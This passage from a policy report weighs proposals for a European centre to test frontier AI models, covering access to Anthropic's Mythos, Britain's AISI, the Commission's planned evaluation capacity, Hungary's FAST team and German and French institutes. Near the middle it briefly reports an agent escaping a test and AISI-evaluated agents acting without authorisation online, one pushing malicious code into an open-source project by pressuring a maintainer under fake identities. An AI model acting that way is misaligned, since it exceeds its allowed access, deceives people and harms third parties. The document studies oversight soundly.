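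The evidence about Washington is stronger. By the end of April the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the programme, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The June order then cut off foreigners altogether. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their newest models until American authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with AISI having tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a few weeks earlier.

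British officials suspected that Anthropic had also withheld Mythos 5.1 at the US government's request, but nobody has confirmed this. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee only that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the Trump administration dropped its objection to sharing models with AISI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the change followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI's skills may have helped his case, but they were not enough to restore access without a minister's intervention.

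AISI had Mythos in April, and the first reports of American opposition to wider access came about three weeks after the announcement, so that opposition does not explain who got access first. Most plausibly, Anthropic chose its first testers largely on trust and track record, and the American government became the main obstacle to wider access from June. In May, Anthropic's criteria and American opposition probably both limited access, but the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

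With a few years of published tests, a secure place to run models and an obvious contact for Anthropic, a European centre would have had a fair chance of getting access to Mythos Preview alongside AISI in April. It might then have had about nine weeks with the model before the June order, enough to warn European banks and network operators based on its own results. But it could not have made the Commission's powers begin sooner, and the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for trusted foreign institutes. MLex reported in July that a South Korean official described unease among the leading national institutes about Washington's influence over releases, so even countries that already had such a body were worried about this.

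Since August, a centre could also have helped the Commission use its powers over models sold in Europe. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36 people, according to The Next Web. In November the Office hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to model cyber risks, develop tests and assess models on demand (ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*). The contract adds testers, but it doesn't oblige an American company to share a model it sells only in the United States.

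### Judging a model and using it for defence

People wanted access to Mythos for two different purposes, which much of the debate did not distinguish. Evaluators want to know the worst a model can do. Ideally, they get a version with its safeguards removed, a large computing budget and some weeks to test it before release, and they do most of the work on practice networks built for the test. Defenders, such as hospitals and software companies, want to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own code, and they need access for as long as that code keeps changing.

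ENISA's case shows how easily the two get mixed up. The offer in late May was for membership of Project Glasswing, whose participants may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. It is unclear whether measuring how well a model attacks a practice network counts as defence. Disagreement over this would explain some of the months of negotiation, although neither side has published the terms. They also have not said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. If the model's safeguards are on, a low score might reflect them rather than its underlying ability.

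ENISA appears to be doing some evaluation. In October it was testing models from the French company Mistral for their ability to find, fix and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). This is useful practice and needs no permission from Washington, but Mistral's models are well behind the American ones.

In April, Britain had the first kind of access but little of the second. If Info.sk is right that AISI was the only foreign organisation with the model, British banks could read the institute's warning but could not search their own systems with Mythos, while the largest American banks could. The difference may be large, since some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).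 The organisations counted these flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many have been repaired, so the figure is weak evidence of how much safer anyone is.

A centre that evaluates models would not automatically secure access to them for defence, which requires a much larger agreement. An evaluation agreement covers a small team for a limited time. Defending Europe's hospitals, banks and power grids would mean giving thousands of people lasting access to a dangerous tool, under contracts that somebody has to pay for and that the American government may treat as exports. Anthropic still treats customers differently. On 1 December it offered Mythos 5.2, its latest version, through Amazon's American government cloud to security teams in the US public sector that pass its checks. A supplier may also grant one kind of access without the other. OpenAI's *Strengthening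 NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the company gives NATO's communications agency advanced models to protect the alliance's networks, and that arrangement doesn't depend on NATO having an institute that evaluates them.

Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, disagrees, arguing that AI security institutes offer one of the shortest routes to government use of frontier models. The institutes deal directly with the companies and employ people who understand the technology, so they could negotiate on behalf of the armed forces and security agencies. Grimm suggests running American models on secure, offline computers in each European country, much as Britain controls its nuclear weapons but relies on the United States for maintenance. Washington would find these computers harder to switch off, though they would still need updates from an American company.

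Grimm is probably right that an institute's staff would make good negotiators, but the essay gives no example of an institute whose tests led to access for defensive use by the rest of its government. The EU would also need people to act on the flaws the models find. Anthropic expects checking reported flaws to become the bottleneck and advises managers to assign more staff to checks and repairs. In Europe, those staff would be needed at thousands of separate organisations.

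## What European bodies have been proposed?

The European Commission has promised one new body for testing frontier models, an "EU evaluation capacity" that is due to start work in 2027. Companies could choose it as an outside tester, but it would have no power over them. In October 2026 Hungary proposed a team of EU experts who would monitor the development of frontier models and could stop it if a model looked too dangerous. Several governments and groups of experts have also asked for more European testing without naming an institution to do it.

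### Early ideas, 2023 to 2025

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said on 1 November 2023 that the EU was aiming for a "permanent research structure" under the AI Act. Britain and the United States were announcing their own AI safety institutes at a summit in England at the time, and she wanted the EU structure to cooperate with them to avoid duplicating work, according to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023). Negotiators had not yet agreed on the Act, and Sifted's report of her remarks mentions no location, budget or powers for the structure.

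Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitisation, told Sifted that she would rather see companies pool their safety research in something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. That panel does no experiments of its own, so a close copy could have summarised what companies knew about their models but would not have tested them. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's junior minister for digital affairs, expected the new institutes to link up with centres of expertise that an international partnership on AI had already launched in France and Canada.

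The AI Office eventually took on much of the role that Jourová had described. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, March 2025) treated the Office as AISI's counterpart, describing the two as the primary bodies for AI safety and security in their jurisdictions, with overlapping mandates. It discussed how closely they should work together, from full collaboration to complete separation. The comparison fit their formal roles, but a year later AISI tested Mythos Preview, while the AI Office never received the model.

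Farrell concluded from the Mythos announcement that the EU should strengthen the AI Office using lessons from AISI, including better pay and faster hiring. The Office's experts would also be able to contact Commission President Ursula von der Leyen directly if a model's abilities suddenly jumped, and she and the national leaders would have their own AI advisers. The plan would keep testing together with enforcement, which Farrell sees as the EU's main advantage over Britain.

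### The Commission's evaluation capacity

The European Commission made its own proposal, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, on 7 July 2026, while ENISA was still negotiating for access to Mythos. The Commission says that most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU. It considers it urgent to have some of this expertise, and the infrastructure it requires, in Europe. It also complains that decisions about who can use frontier models are often made abroad, by criteria that outsiders cannot see.

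In its plan, the Commission proposes a "dedicated call" to establish an EU evaluation capacity. A call usually invites organisations to apply for EU money, so the capacity could be a single institute or a consortium of universities, companies and national bodies. The Commission wants it to build on emerging expertise in the member states, but the plan does not specify a city, a legal form or a parent institution.

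The capacity would measure what models can do and check whether developers' safeguards work. Its tests must cover cybersecurity, a field in which the European Commission thinks Europe has enough first-rate specialists to lead. Other fields appear to be optional, although the Commission also hopes for early warnings about risks in biotechnology. A bidder could apparently meet the minimum with a laboratory that tests only cybersecurity, whereas AISI tests for a much wider range of dangers. The terms of the call will therefore determine whether Europe gets a general safety centre or a specialised one.

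The capacity's results would reach the AI Office through the Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter requires companies that signed it to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. When a company sends the AI Office its Model Report, which explains how it assessed and reduced a model's risks, it must attach any external evaluations it has.

Suppose a company plans to sell a new model in Europe and picks the EU capacity as its evaluator. The testers find that the model can break into a simulated company network and that a simple change of wording gets past its safeguards. The company can strengthen the safeguards and ask for another test, or it can release the model anyway and argue in its Model Report that the risk is acceptable. Either way, the AI Office receives the findings and can use its own powers, which range from requesting information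 to ordering restrictions on the model.

The capacity could neither authorise nor block the release. The European Commission specifies that the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, which checks a product against the law and certifies it for sale. AISI cannot authorise or block a release either, but it reports to a government with no legal power over the developer, while the capacity's findings would go to a regulator that can impose fines.

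That advantage depends on companies choosing the capacity. The Commission describes it as "a European choice for third-party evaluations", and a company could choose an American or British tester instead. A company that has not signed the Code also has no duty under it to hire an external evaluator. The plan therefore does not entitle the capacity to access a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations. If the AI Office opened a formal evaluation of a model on the European market, it could get the capacity's staff access by appointing them as independent experts, but the plan's section on the capacity doesn't mention this.

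The capacity would also have to fit in with the testers the AI Office already pays. The consortia led by FAR.AI and Capgemini work for the regulator, whereas the capacity would mainly evaluate models for developers, but the same few specialists might want to do both. An organisation that tested a model for its developer and then advised the AI Office on it would be reviewing its own work, so the call needs a rule about such cases.

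In the same part of the plan, the European Commission also promises to propose criteria for external evaluators under the Code and clarify what qualifications they need. This promise has received less attention but could have more effect, because the criteria would apply to every evaluator a signatory uses, wherever it is. If they are strict, a company could no longer satisfy the Code by hiring a friendly consultant, even if it never uses the EU capacity. But the Commission would be setting the standard for both a body it funds and that body's competitors, and foreign testers may well complain if the standard suits the European one.

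The plan's passage on the capacity gives no budget or eligibility rules, and it is unclear whether the call had opened by early December. The plan does give figures for other promises, such as €200 million for research and development in AI and cybersecurity by the end of the current EU budget period. Without a budget, nobody can tell whether the capacity will be comparable to AISI. A ban on non-European partners would exclude organisations like FAR.AI, while open eligibility rules could leave much of the expertise abroad.

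The start date is also uncertain. According to the European Commission's press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the capacity should be operational in 2027, but the plan itself only commits the Commission to "support the establishment" of the capacity in that year. A bidder has to win the call, hire testers and set up secure computers before the first evaluation can begin. Anthropic alone released four versions of Mythos between April and December 2026, so even if the capacity starts promptly, it will start several models after the one that embarrassed the EU.

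### A testing platform for defenders

The Commission announced a second testing project in the same plan, which is easily confused with the first. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to develop a secure platform where hospitals, banks, energy companies and public authorities can try out AI for defending their networks. The platform is due by the end of 2026, and the Joint Research Centre may upgrade one it already runs rather than build a new one.

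The platform will use cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of real networks. A power company could test a model on a copy of its control system to see whether it finds flaws, repairs them and keeps the system running, with no danger to the actual grid. The European Commission wants to adapt existing ranges where it can and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can offer their own ranges and may receive summaries of the results in return.

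Participants will bring their own access keys, the codes that let their software use a company's model. The platform therefore won't give anyone access to a model, so a hospital without access to Mythos can't test it there. Participants will also pay their own costs, use their own tools and be responsible for their own methods, while ENISA controls who may use the platform and combines the results. The results may be hard to combine, because two banks that test the same model with different tools could get very different scores.

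According to the European Commission, testing AI for defence and evaluating a model's risks require different skills and resources, and the platform will not check whether models comply with the AI Act. A model could also be a poor defensive tool and still be dangerous. If it found hundreds of flaws but wrote unreliable repairs, it would disappoint a hospital's security team but alarm a risk evaluator, because an attacker needs only the flaws. This combination is quite plausible, since the Commission observes that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them.

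For organisations that still lack access, the Commission and ENISA are writing a "European Blueprint", also due by the end of 2026. It will suggest criteria developers could use to decide which European authorities, companies and researchers get their most capable cybersecurity models. It will also include plans for when a company or foreign government withdraws access, as happened in June when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. The Commission will also look into buying access jointly with member states. The Blueprint is guidance and creates no new duties for developers, so it will work only if they find its criteria convincing.

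### Calls for more expertise

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published in September 2026, is the most ambitious outside proposal of the year. It covers access to frontier AI, economic strength, protection from AI-related crises and the quality of public institutions, with testing only a small part. Its contributors include Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the Commission, and the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion. They took part in a personal capacity, and the project accepted no money or editorial direction from companies, governments or EU institutions. The strategy is not a consensus document, so Vestager and Aghion may not support every recommendation.

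The strategy treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It focuses on securing access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. It makes more than 40 recommendations. According to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026), these include bringing frontier AI expertise and technology into EU institutions and adding AI threats to crisis plans. Another, reported in Krone's *Experten-Papier*, is that Europe should become the world market leader in testing and security technology.

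Neither news report lists a new safety institute among the recommendations. "Bringing expertise into EU institutions" could mean founding a centre, but it could equally mean hiring more people at the AI Office. The ambition to lead the market in testing technology points instead to private companies that sell tests and security tools to developers around the world. These companies would give developers a commercial reason to work with Europe, but a company paid by developers has less freedom than a public institute to publish bad news about them.

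The strategy would have Europe commit €100 billion to data centres and raise its share of the world's computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030, Tech.eu reports. AISI's £100 million in public funding is roughly a thousandth of that. If the EU can seriously consider spending that much, lack of money is not the main reason it has no testing centre, although paying individual experts enough is a separate problem.

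The Commission's own expert group was no more specific. In April, the AI Office held the first meeting of its Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which brings together developers, investors, academics, think tanks and officials. In July, the Office published the findings of more than 100 experts, who asked for the "necessary capacity and structures, within and across institutions", according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The summary contains no proposal for a safety centre and puts computing infrastructure and energy first, which is unsurprising because the Office had asked the forum mainly about competitiveness and European control over the technology.

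Some of the Commission's other projects exist mainly to help Europe build models, although their names suggest safety testing. The European Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission is preparing with France and Germany, is to pursue research, attract talent and support new companies. RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, funds a network of "Frontier AI Labs" for research. Neither project is responsible for evaluating other companies' models, though their scientists could help a testing centre.

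The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers came closer to asking for an independent centre in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026. In it, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors argue that traditional safeguards for new technology are no longer enough for AI. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act properly and resist pressure to weaken its existing laws. Low-risk uses of AI could move faster, but the advisers want stronger testing and human oversight before anyone deploys systems that act with a lot of autonomy or whose effects are hard to reverse.

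The advisers recommend that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and "non-European actors" that develop it. They mention scientific expertise and evaluation infrastructure, and want continuous monitoring and lessons from near misses as well as accidents. The statement's abstract does not mention a new body, so the Commission could argue that its own evaluation capacity meets the recommendation. But the advisers' standard of independence is demanding. If the Commission could evaluate only models whose developers had chosen to work with it, it would depend on those companies for access, and also on the US government if Washington can block that access.

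### Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team

In October 2026 the Hungarian government published an informal discussion paper meant to start an international debate on regulating AI. Among other ideas, it proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to the Hungarian news site 444, Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said on 1 December that the experts could get involved at AI companies while a model is still in development or testing, assess its risks, and intervene if necessary. They could slow down or even stop work on a model they considered dangerous.

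The Hungarian proposals would require independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. The evaluators would be vetted in advance, hold security clearances and work to anticipate incidents, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary also wants a network of national contact points that companies would alert if they lost control of a model.

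Tanács argues that voluntary promises by developers are not enough and that governments have to take over. He also thinks European countries would achieve far more together than separately. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay with similar suggestions, including involving independent outside experts in development and testing. Newsbomb reports that Amodei's essay also proposed legislation, so he too supports going beyond voluntary promises.

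The proposal has a clear advantage over the EU's present powers because FAST could stop work on a model before release, whereas a recall comes too late once the model's files are public. FAST would also cover accidents during testing, such as the escape of OpenAI's agent in July, which the AI Act may not cover. An outside expert who watched the preparations for that test might have asked whether the environment was sealed off.

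But the AI Act gives the EU no obvious legal basis for such a team, because it exempts development before a model reaches the market. To give FAST the power to stop development, the EU would probably have to amend the Act or persuade companies to accept the team by contract. It could, for example, make the team's presence a condition for selling a model in Europe. A developer would then have to decide whether access to the European market was worth giving officials the power to stop its work.

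FAST would also need access to laboratories outside the EU, where most frontier developers do their research. Tanács wants the EU to initiate an international agreement, which could solve this problem if the United States joined. The United States looks unlikely to join for now, given the American centre's mandate to resist foreign rules. FAST would be easier to set up for European developers such as Mistral, but their models are behind the American ones and therefore less urgent to watch.

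In Tanács's description, the experts would measure a risk, judge whether it was acceptable and act on their judgement. The British Commons committee would split this work between AISI, ministers and a regulator. Combining the jobs would save time when a model is already misbehaving. But halting a project worth billions of euros involves a political choice about how much risk to accept, and companies would demand to know who had authorised a few experts to make it. This objection would be much weaker if FAST could only recommend a halt and the Commission had to order it, though that would add some delay. The press accounts of the Hungarian proposal do not make clear who would have the final decision, and they mention no seat, budget or start date for the team.

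### How governments have responded

Other governments besides Hungary want binding rules. In September the Dutch government published a joint call for mandatory testing of frontier AI from the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also raised the possibility of an international oversight body. If such a body did its own testing, it could make a European centre partly redundant, but the EU can hardly plan on having it soon because so many governments would have to agree on its powers.

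Finland and Estonia made a more modest request in a letter before an informal meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November. According to Calea Europeană, they asked for a common plan for serious AI incidents and "an independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks. They also called for investment in European frontier models, which they see as the foundation of any European influence over AI. They think Europe can still compete with the leading developers and should learn to manage the risks as it does so.

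The Dublin meeting was the leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports plans for large computing centres and an estimate that Europe needs to invest at least €500 billion in its own technology, but no decision on a testing body. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, which is their next obvious chance to take up a proposal like Hungary's.

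When the EU's digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, Tanács asked the Union to take a common position and push for an international agreement. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, also wanted Europe to play an important part in setting the rules. She said she disagreed with any parts of the world that might think AI safety is their business and not Europe's. Estonia's minister, Liisa-Ly Pakosta, called for a global understanding of new risks such as autonomous weapons and AI-generated propaganda.

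Other participants had different priorities. Commission vice-president Virkkunen said Anthropic's newly reported results on the mathematics behind encryption standards showed that Europe needed very strong cybersecurity and close coordination between governments and industry. Poland's Dariusz Standerski asked for more investment and automated responses to cyberattacks, and German minister Karsten Wildberger said Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* quotes no minister except Tanács on the plan for outside evaluators.

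The ministers' remarks are therefore much better evidence of support for international cooperation than for FAST. A minister can favour a global agreement without wanting to give EU experts the power to stop a company's work, and that power could be the hardest part of FAST to accept for a government that hopes to attract AI developers. By contrast, the Commission's capacity needs no new law and does not require any company to admit a tester it has not chosen. This probably explains why it is the only proposal for evaluating frontier models with a planned start date.

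### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Seat | Tasks | Basis for access to models | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Permanent research structure" (Jourová, 2023) | Under the AI Act | Research, in cooperation with the British and American institutes | None reported | None reported |
| Stronger AI Office (Farrell, April 2026) | European Commission | Add expertise like AISI's to the Office's enforcement work | The AI Act | The Commission's existing powers, up to a recall |
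| EU evaluation capacity (Commission, due in 2027) | Not yet specified | Test models' abilities and safeguards, with cybersecurity compulsory | Developers choose it as their external evaluator | None, but its reports reach the AI Office |
| Secure testing platform (Commission, due by the end of 2026) | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Try out AI for defending networks | Participants use their own access keys | None |
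| *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (September 2026) | EU institutions | Bring in frontier AI expertise and lead the market in testing technology | None reported | None reported |
| FAST (Hungary, October 2026) | None reported | Assess risks during development and testing | Compulsory presence in laboratories, which would probably need a new law or agreement | Could slow or stop development |
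| Independent evaluation capacity (Finland and Estonia, November 2026) | None reported | Evaluate the most advanced models and their risks | None reported | None reported |
| Joint statement of the Commission's science and ethics advisers (November 2026) | No body named in the abstract | Evaluate AI independently of developers and non-European actors | None given in the abstract | None given in the abstract |

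## Could national institutes do the job instead?

Germany and France have set up national bodies to evaluate advanced AI, and a network of such bodies could do much of what people want from a European centre. National institutes can start without an EU law, and they have closer ties to intelligence services than the Commission does. But they cannot enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and Germany's institute is still at an early stage.

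### Germany's institute

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety and security institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany had endorsed international plans for such institutes more than two years earlier, at a summit in Seoul. The matter probably became urgent because the German government could not get access to Claude Mythos at first. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said the institute's experts should quickly test new models like Mythos and advise the government on them. He named the British institute as an example to follow, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that Bitkom, the digital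 industry association, wants Germany to follow the British approach "as closely as possible".

So far the German institute looks quite different from AISI. It began as a "virtual" institution, run by the interior and digital ministries and drawing on two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, handles security, while the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, handles safety. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* explains "safety" as protection from unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late. That is closer to ordinary product safety than to AISI's work on loss of control. It is unclear which authority would take charge if an agent escaped from a test and broke into a real company. According to Pralle and colleagues, however, proposals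 for the institute's long-term work include loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The institute, now called AISI Deutschland, is meant to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced models for Germany, advise the government, work on common standards with foreign partners, and share security findings with business and civil society. It will not regulate anyone. The government plans to widen its remit in a second phase but has not said how far. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Bitkom wants the institute to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in work, health care and policing as well. The narrower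 remit would be more useful to a European network, since other German authorities already deal with privacy and employment law but none has AISI's experience with frontier models.

The two authorities had started work by early August, and the institute formally opened in Berlin on 31 August. It has been in contact with its French and British counterparts and the AI Office. Its location for the second phase is undecided, and the state of Saarland has offered to pay the rent for a while. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reports that on 27 October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding. Hesse (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, reported the same day that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic but had not itself tested Mythos.

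Most German proposals call for annual funding of €60 million to €75 million, close to the £66 million a year that Pralle and colleagues give for AISI. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) suggests €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that. But German law normally stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest a limited company owned entirely by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more where it has compelling reasons, and gives it more freedom to carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years. The German parliament would have to grant the new institute similar exemptions, because it would not get them just by being a company.

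### France's INESIA

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in early 2025 without creating a new legal entity. INESIA coordinates four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it jointly.

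This gave INESIA people and equipment from the start. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Inria and LNE already had a joint evaluation centre in 2024 to develop new tests, provide the infrastructure to run them and organise regular evaluation campaigns. But each of the four organisations also has other work, so testing a frontier model that arrives at short notice has to compete with it.

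INESIA's published work includes joint tests of AI agents with other countries' institutes in 2025. It has published much less than AISI about individual frontier models. It also lacked access to Mythos Preview in April, if AISI was the only foreign organisation that had it.

Italy joined the same international network of institutes as Germany in 2024, but the Centre for Future Generations left both countries out of its comparison because they had announced little about their plans. Germany has since acted, so for now a European network would depend mainly on Germany and France.

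### The case for a national route

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a national institute can investigate threats that the AI Office might have no mandate to pursue. Pralle and colleagues explain that the AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU market and by harm that can spread widely, not by the danger to a single country. The Act's duties on systemic risk also apply only to general-purpose models. A genome language model, which learns from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen without being a general-purpose model. A German or French institute could test it without first deciding how the Act classifies it.

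Another reason is that intelligence services usually want to control who else sees the secrets they share, which is easier with one trusted partner than with an EU body that answers to 27 governments. The EU is still negotiating a common law on information security in its institutions. At the end of June, national officials were discussing a revised draft of the law's rules on vetting staff who handle classified information, according to the Council of the European Union's *Sicherheitsausschuss, 29./30. Juni 2026* (2026). But a national institute does not get access to secrets automatically. Bitkom argues that Germany needs a new legal basis before its institute can work with classified material.

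National governments can also move quickly. Germany had a working team about eight weeks after the council's decision, whereas the Commission's evaluation capacity is not due until 2027. This speed is less impressive than it sounds, because the German government gave a new task to existing authorities and postponed the difficult decisions about money and staff.

Companies may find a national institute easier to trust than a regulator. In its entry in the German lobbying register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), OpenAI supports a German institute and offers to contribute its experience from other countries, but it doesn't promise access to any model.

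A network would also be harder for one government to redirect. Wählisch warns that a new administration can change an institute's purpose, as happened in the United States in 2025. If Germany changed its institute's purpose, the French institute could continue its work, whereas a change at a single European centre would affect every country that relied on it.

### The case against it

The main problem is that too few people know how to test frontier models. If five member states each spent €60 million a year on an institute, they would have €300 million in total, roughly four times AISI's budget, but they would all compete for the same specialists. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report of a 45% rise in pay for AI safety specialists since 2023, and competition between five governments would push pay up further. Each institute might end up with one good biologist and two good hackers,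 whereas a single centre could have built full teams.

Kevin Baum, who helped write a detailed concept for a German institute, shares some of this concern. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, he warns against simply building "another centre" and adding to fragmentation. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations they chose to work with AISI because it did the best work, not because it was first. That evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that one excellent institute would get more access than five mediocre ones.

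Developers would also face repeated requests. Five institutes could mean five contracts, five security reviews and more people who might leak details of an unreleased model. A company worried about theft would have good reason to pick one institute and refuse the others.

Tests can also cause accidents, so every additional institute needs its own strict controls. In July 2026, agents that AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Wählisch recounts that one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. AISI is an experienced institute, and a new one with a handful of staff could make the same mistake.

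Smaller member states would have to rely on the larger ones. Pralle and colleagues write that even Germany depends on what foreign partners choose to share until it builds its own capacity. Latvia or Malta could remain dependent permanently. If the French institute discovered that a model could break into banking software used across Europe, Latvian banks would need to know at once, but France might want to keep the details secret.

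Finally, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. An institute in Berlin could establish that a model is dangerous but have no way to make the developer fix it. Wählisch argues that without a formal process for acting on its evaluations, the German institute could produce impressive research that has no effect.

### Dividing the work by risk

Some of these problems would shrink if each institute specialised. Suppose Germany tests hacking, France tests loss of control, and a third country with a suitable high-security laboratory tests help with biological weapons. For each risk, one institute leads and another repeats a sample of its tests. All three pass their results to the AI Office. When a company puts a new model on sale in the EU, the arrangement could work like this:

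1. **Access.** The institutes sign one joint agreement with the company. This requires no new law, but the company has to consent. If it refuses, the AI Office can open a formal evaluation under Article 92 and appoint specialists from the institutes as its independent experts.
2. **Testing.** Each institute runs its own tests, which existing law allows. The biological tests may contain secret material, however, and another institute can repeat them only if the owner of the secret agrees.
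3. **Reporting.** The institutes can freely send the AI Office general findings, such as a rise in the hacking ability of new models. Whether they can pass on confidential details about a named model depends on their agreement with the company. In an Article 92 evaluation they would be working for the Commission, which must protect trade secrets. Classified findings are harder to share, because the EU treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.
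4. **Action.** The AI Office reviews the results and decides whether to use its powers. It has no deadline for dealing with a warning from a national institute, as it does for a formal alert from its Scientific Panel.

Confidentiality would be a problem even if everyone wanted to cooperate. The Bundesnetzagentur, one of the two authorities that founded Germany's AISI Deutschland, is also the country's central coordinator for the AI Act and supervises AI in product sectors that no other authority covers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The Act lets such an authority ask the Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models when the authority needs this help for its own work. A company that voluntarily gave AISI Deutschland a model to test could therefore lead to an investigation of itself.

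Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, and nothing confidential about individual developers. This would reassure companies, but it conflicts with Wählisch's demand for a way to turn evaluations into action. If the testers found that one model on the market could shut down a hospital's network, a regulator could do little with a report that "some current models" can do so.

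A workable compromise would be to write exceptions to confidentiality into the access agreement. For example, the institute could keep ordinary results confidential but tell the AI Office about any severe weakness the company fails to fix within two weeks. Some companies would probably refuse these terms, but the AI Office could then use its compulsory powers if the model were already on the EU market.

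Classified results need a different solution. Suppose the biological laboratory finds that a model correctly answers a question whose answer is a state secret. The Commission could hardly base an order on this finding, because the company has a right to respond and could challenge the order in court. The laboratory could tell the AI Office, without giving details, that the model's knowledge of an area of biology should be tested further. The consortium led by FAR.AI, which already works for the Office on these risks, could then write unclassified questions of similar difficulty. If the model answered them too, the Commission would have evidence it could show the company. If the danger lay only in the model's knowledge of classified information, the national government would have to persuade the company to act.

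The Commission could pay for much of this arrangement through its planned evaluation capacity, which is supposed to build on expertise in the member states. The BSI and INESIA's members might apply together, if the rules of the call allow it. They would probably do better to leave out the Bundesnetzagentur, since developers' use of the capacity is supposed to be voluntary and few would choose an evaluator that also regulates them.

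## What testing and research would the centre have to do?

Testing frontier models would involve much the same work whether one European centre or several national institutes did it. Testers work out how a model could contribute to a particular harm, measure an ability that the harm depends on, and check whether the developer's safeguards would stop people from misusing that ability. The best public example is AISI's 2026 testing of models' hacking ability, because the institute has published its methods and mistakes as well as its scores.

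### From a path to harm to a test

Testers look for stages of an attack that currently require rare skills, because a model that only helps with a stage any criminal can already manage hardly changes the danger. For example, a gang that wants to shut down a hospital and demand a ransom has to get into the network, find the machines that matter, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next, take over an administrator's account and encrypt the patient records.

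They then need an ability they can measure, such as taking over a company network that the model already has access to.

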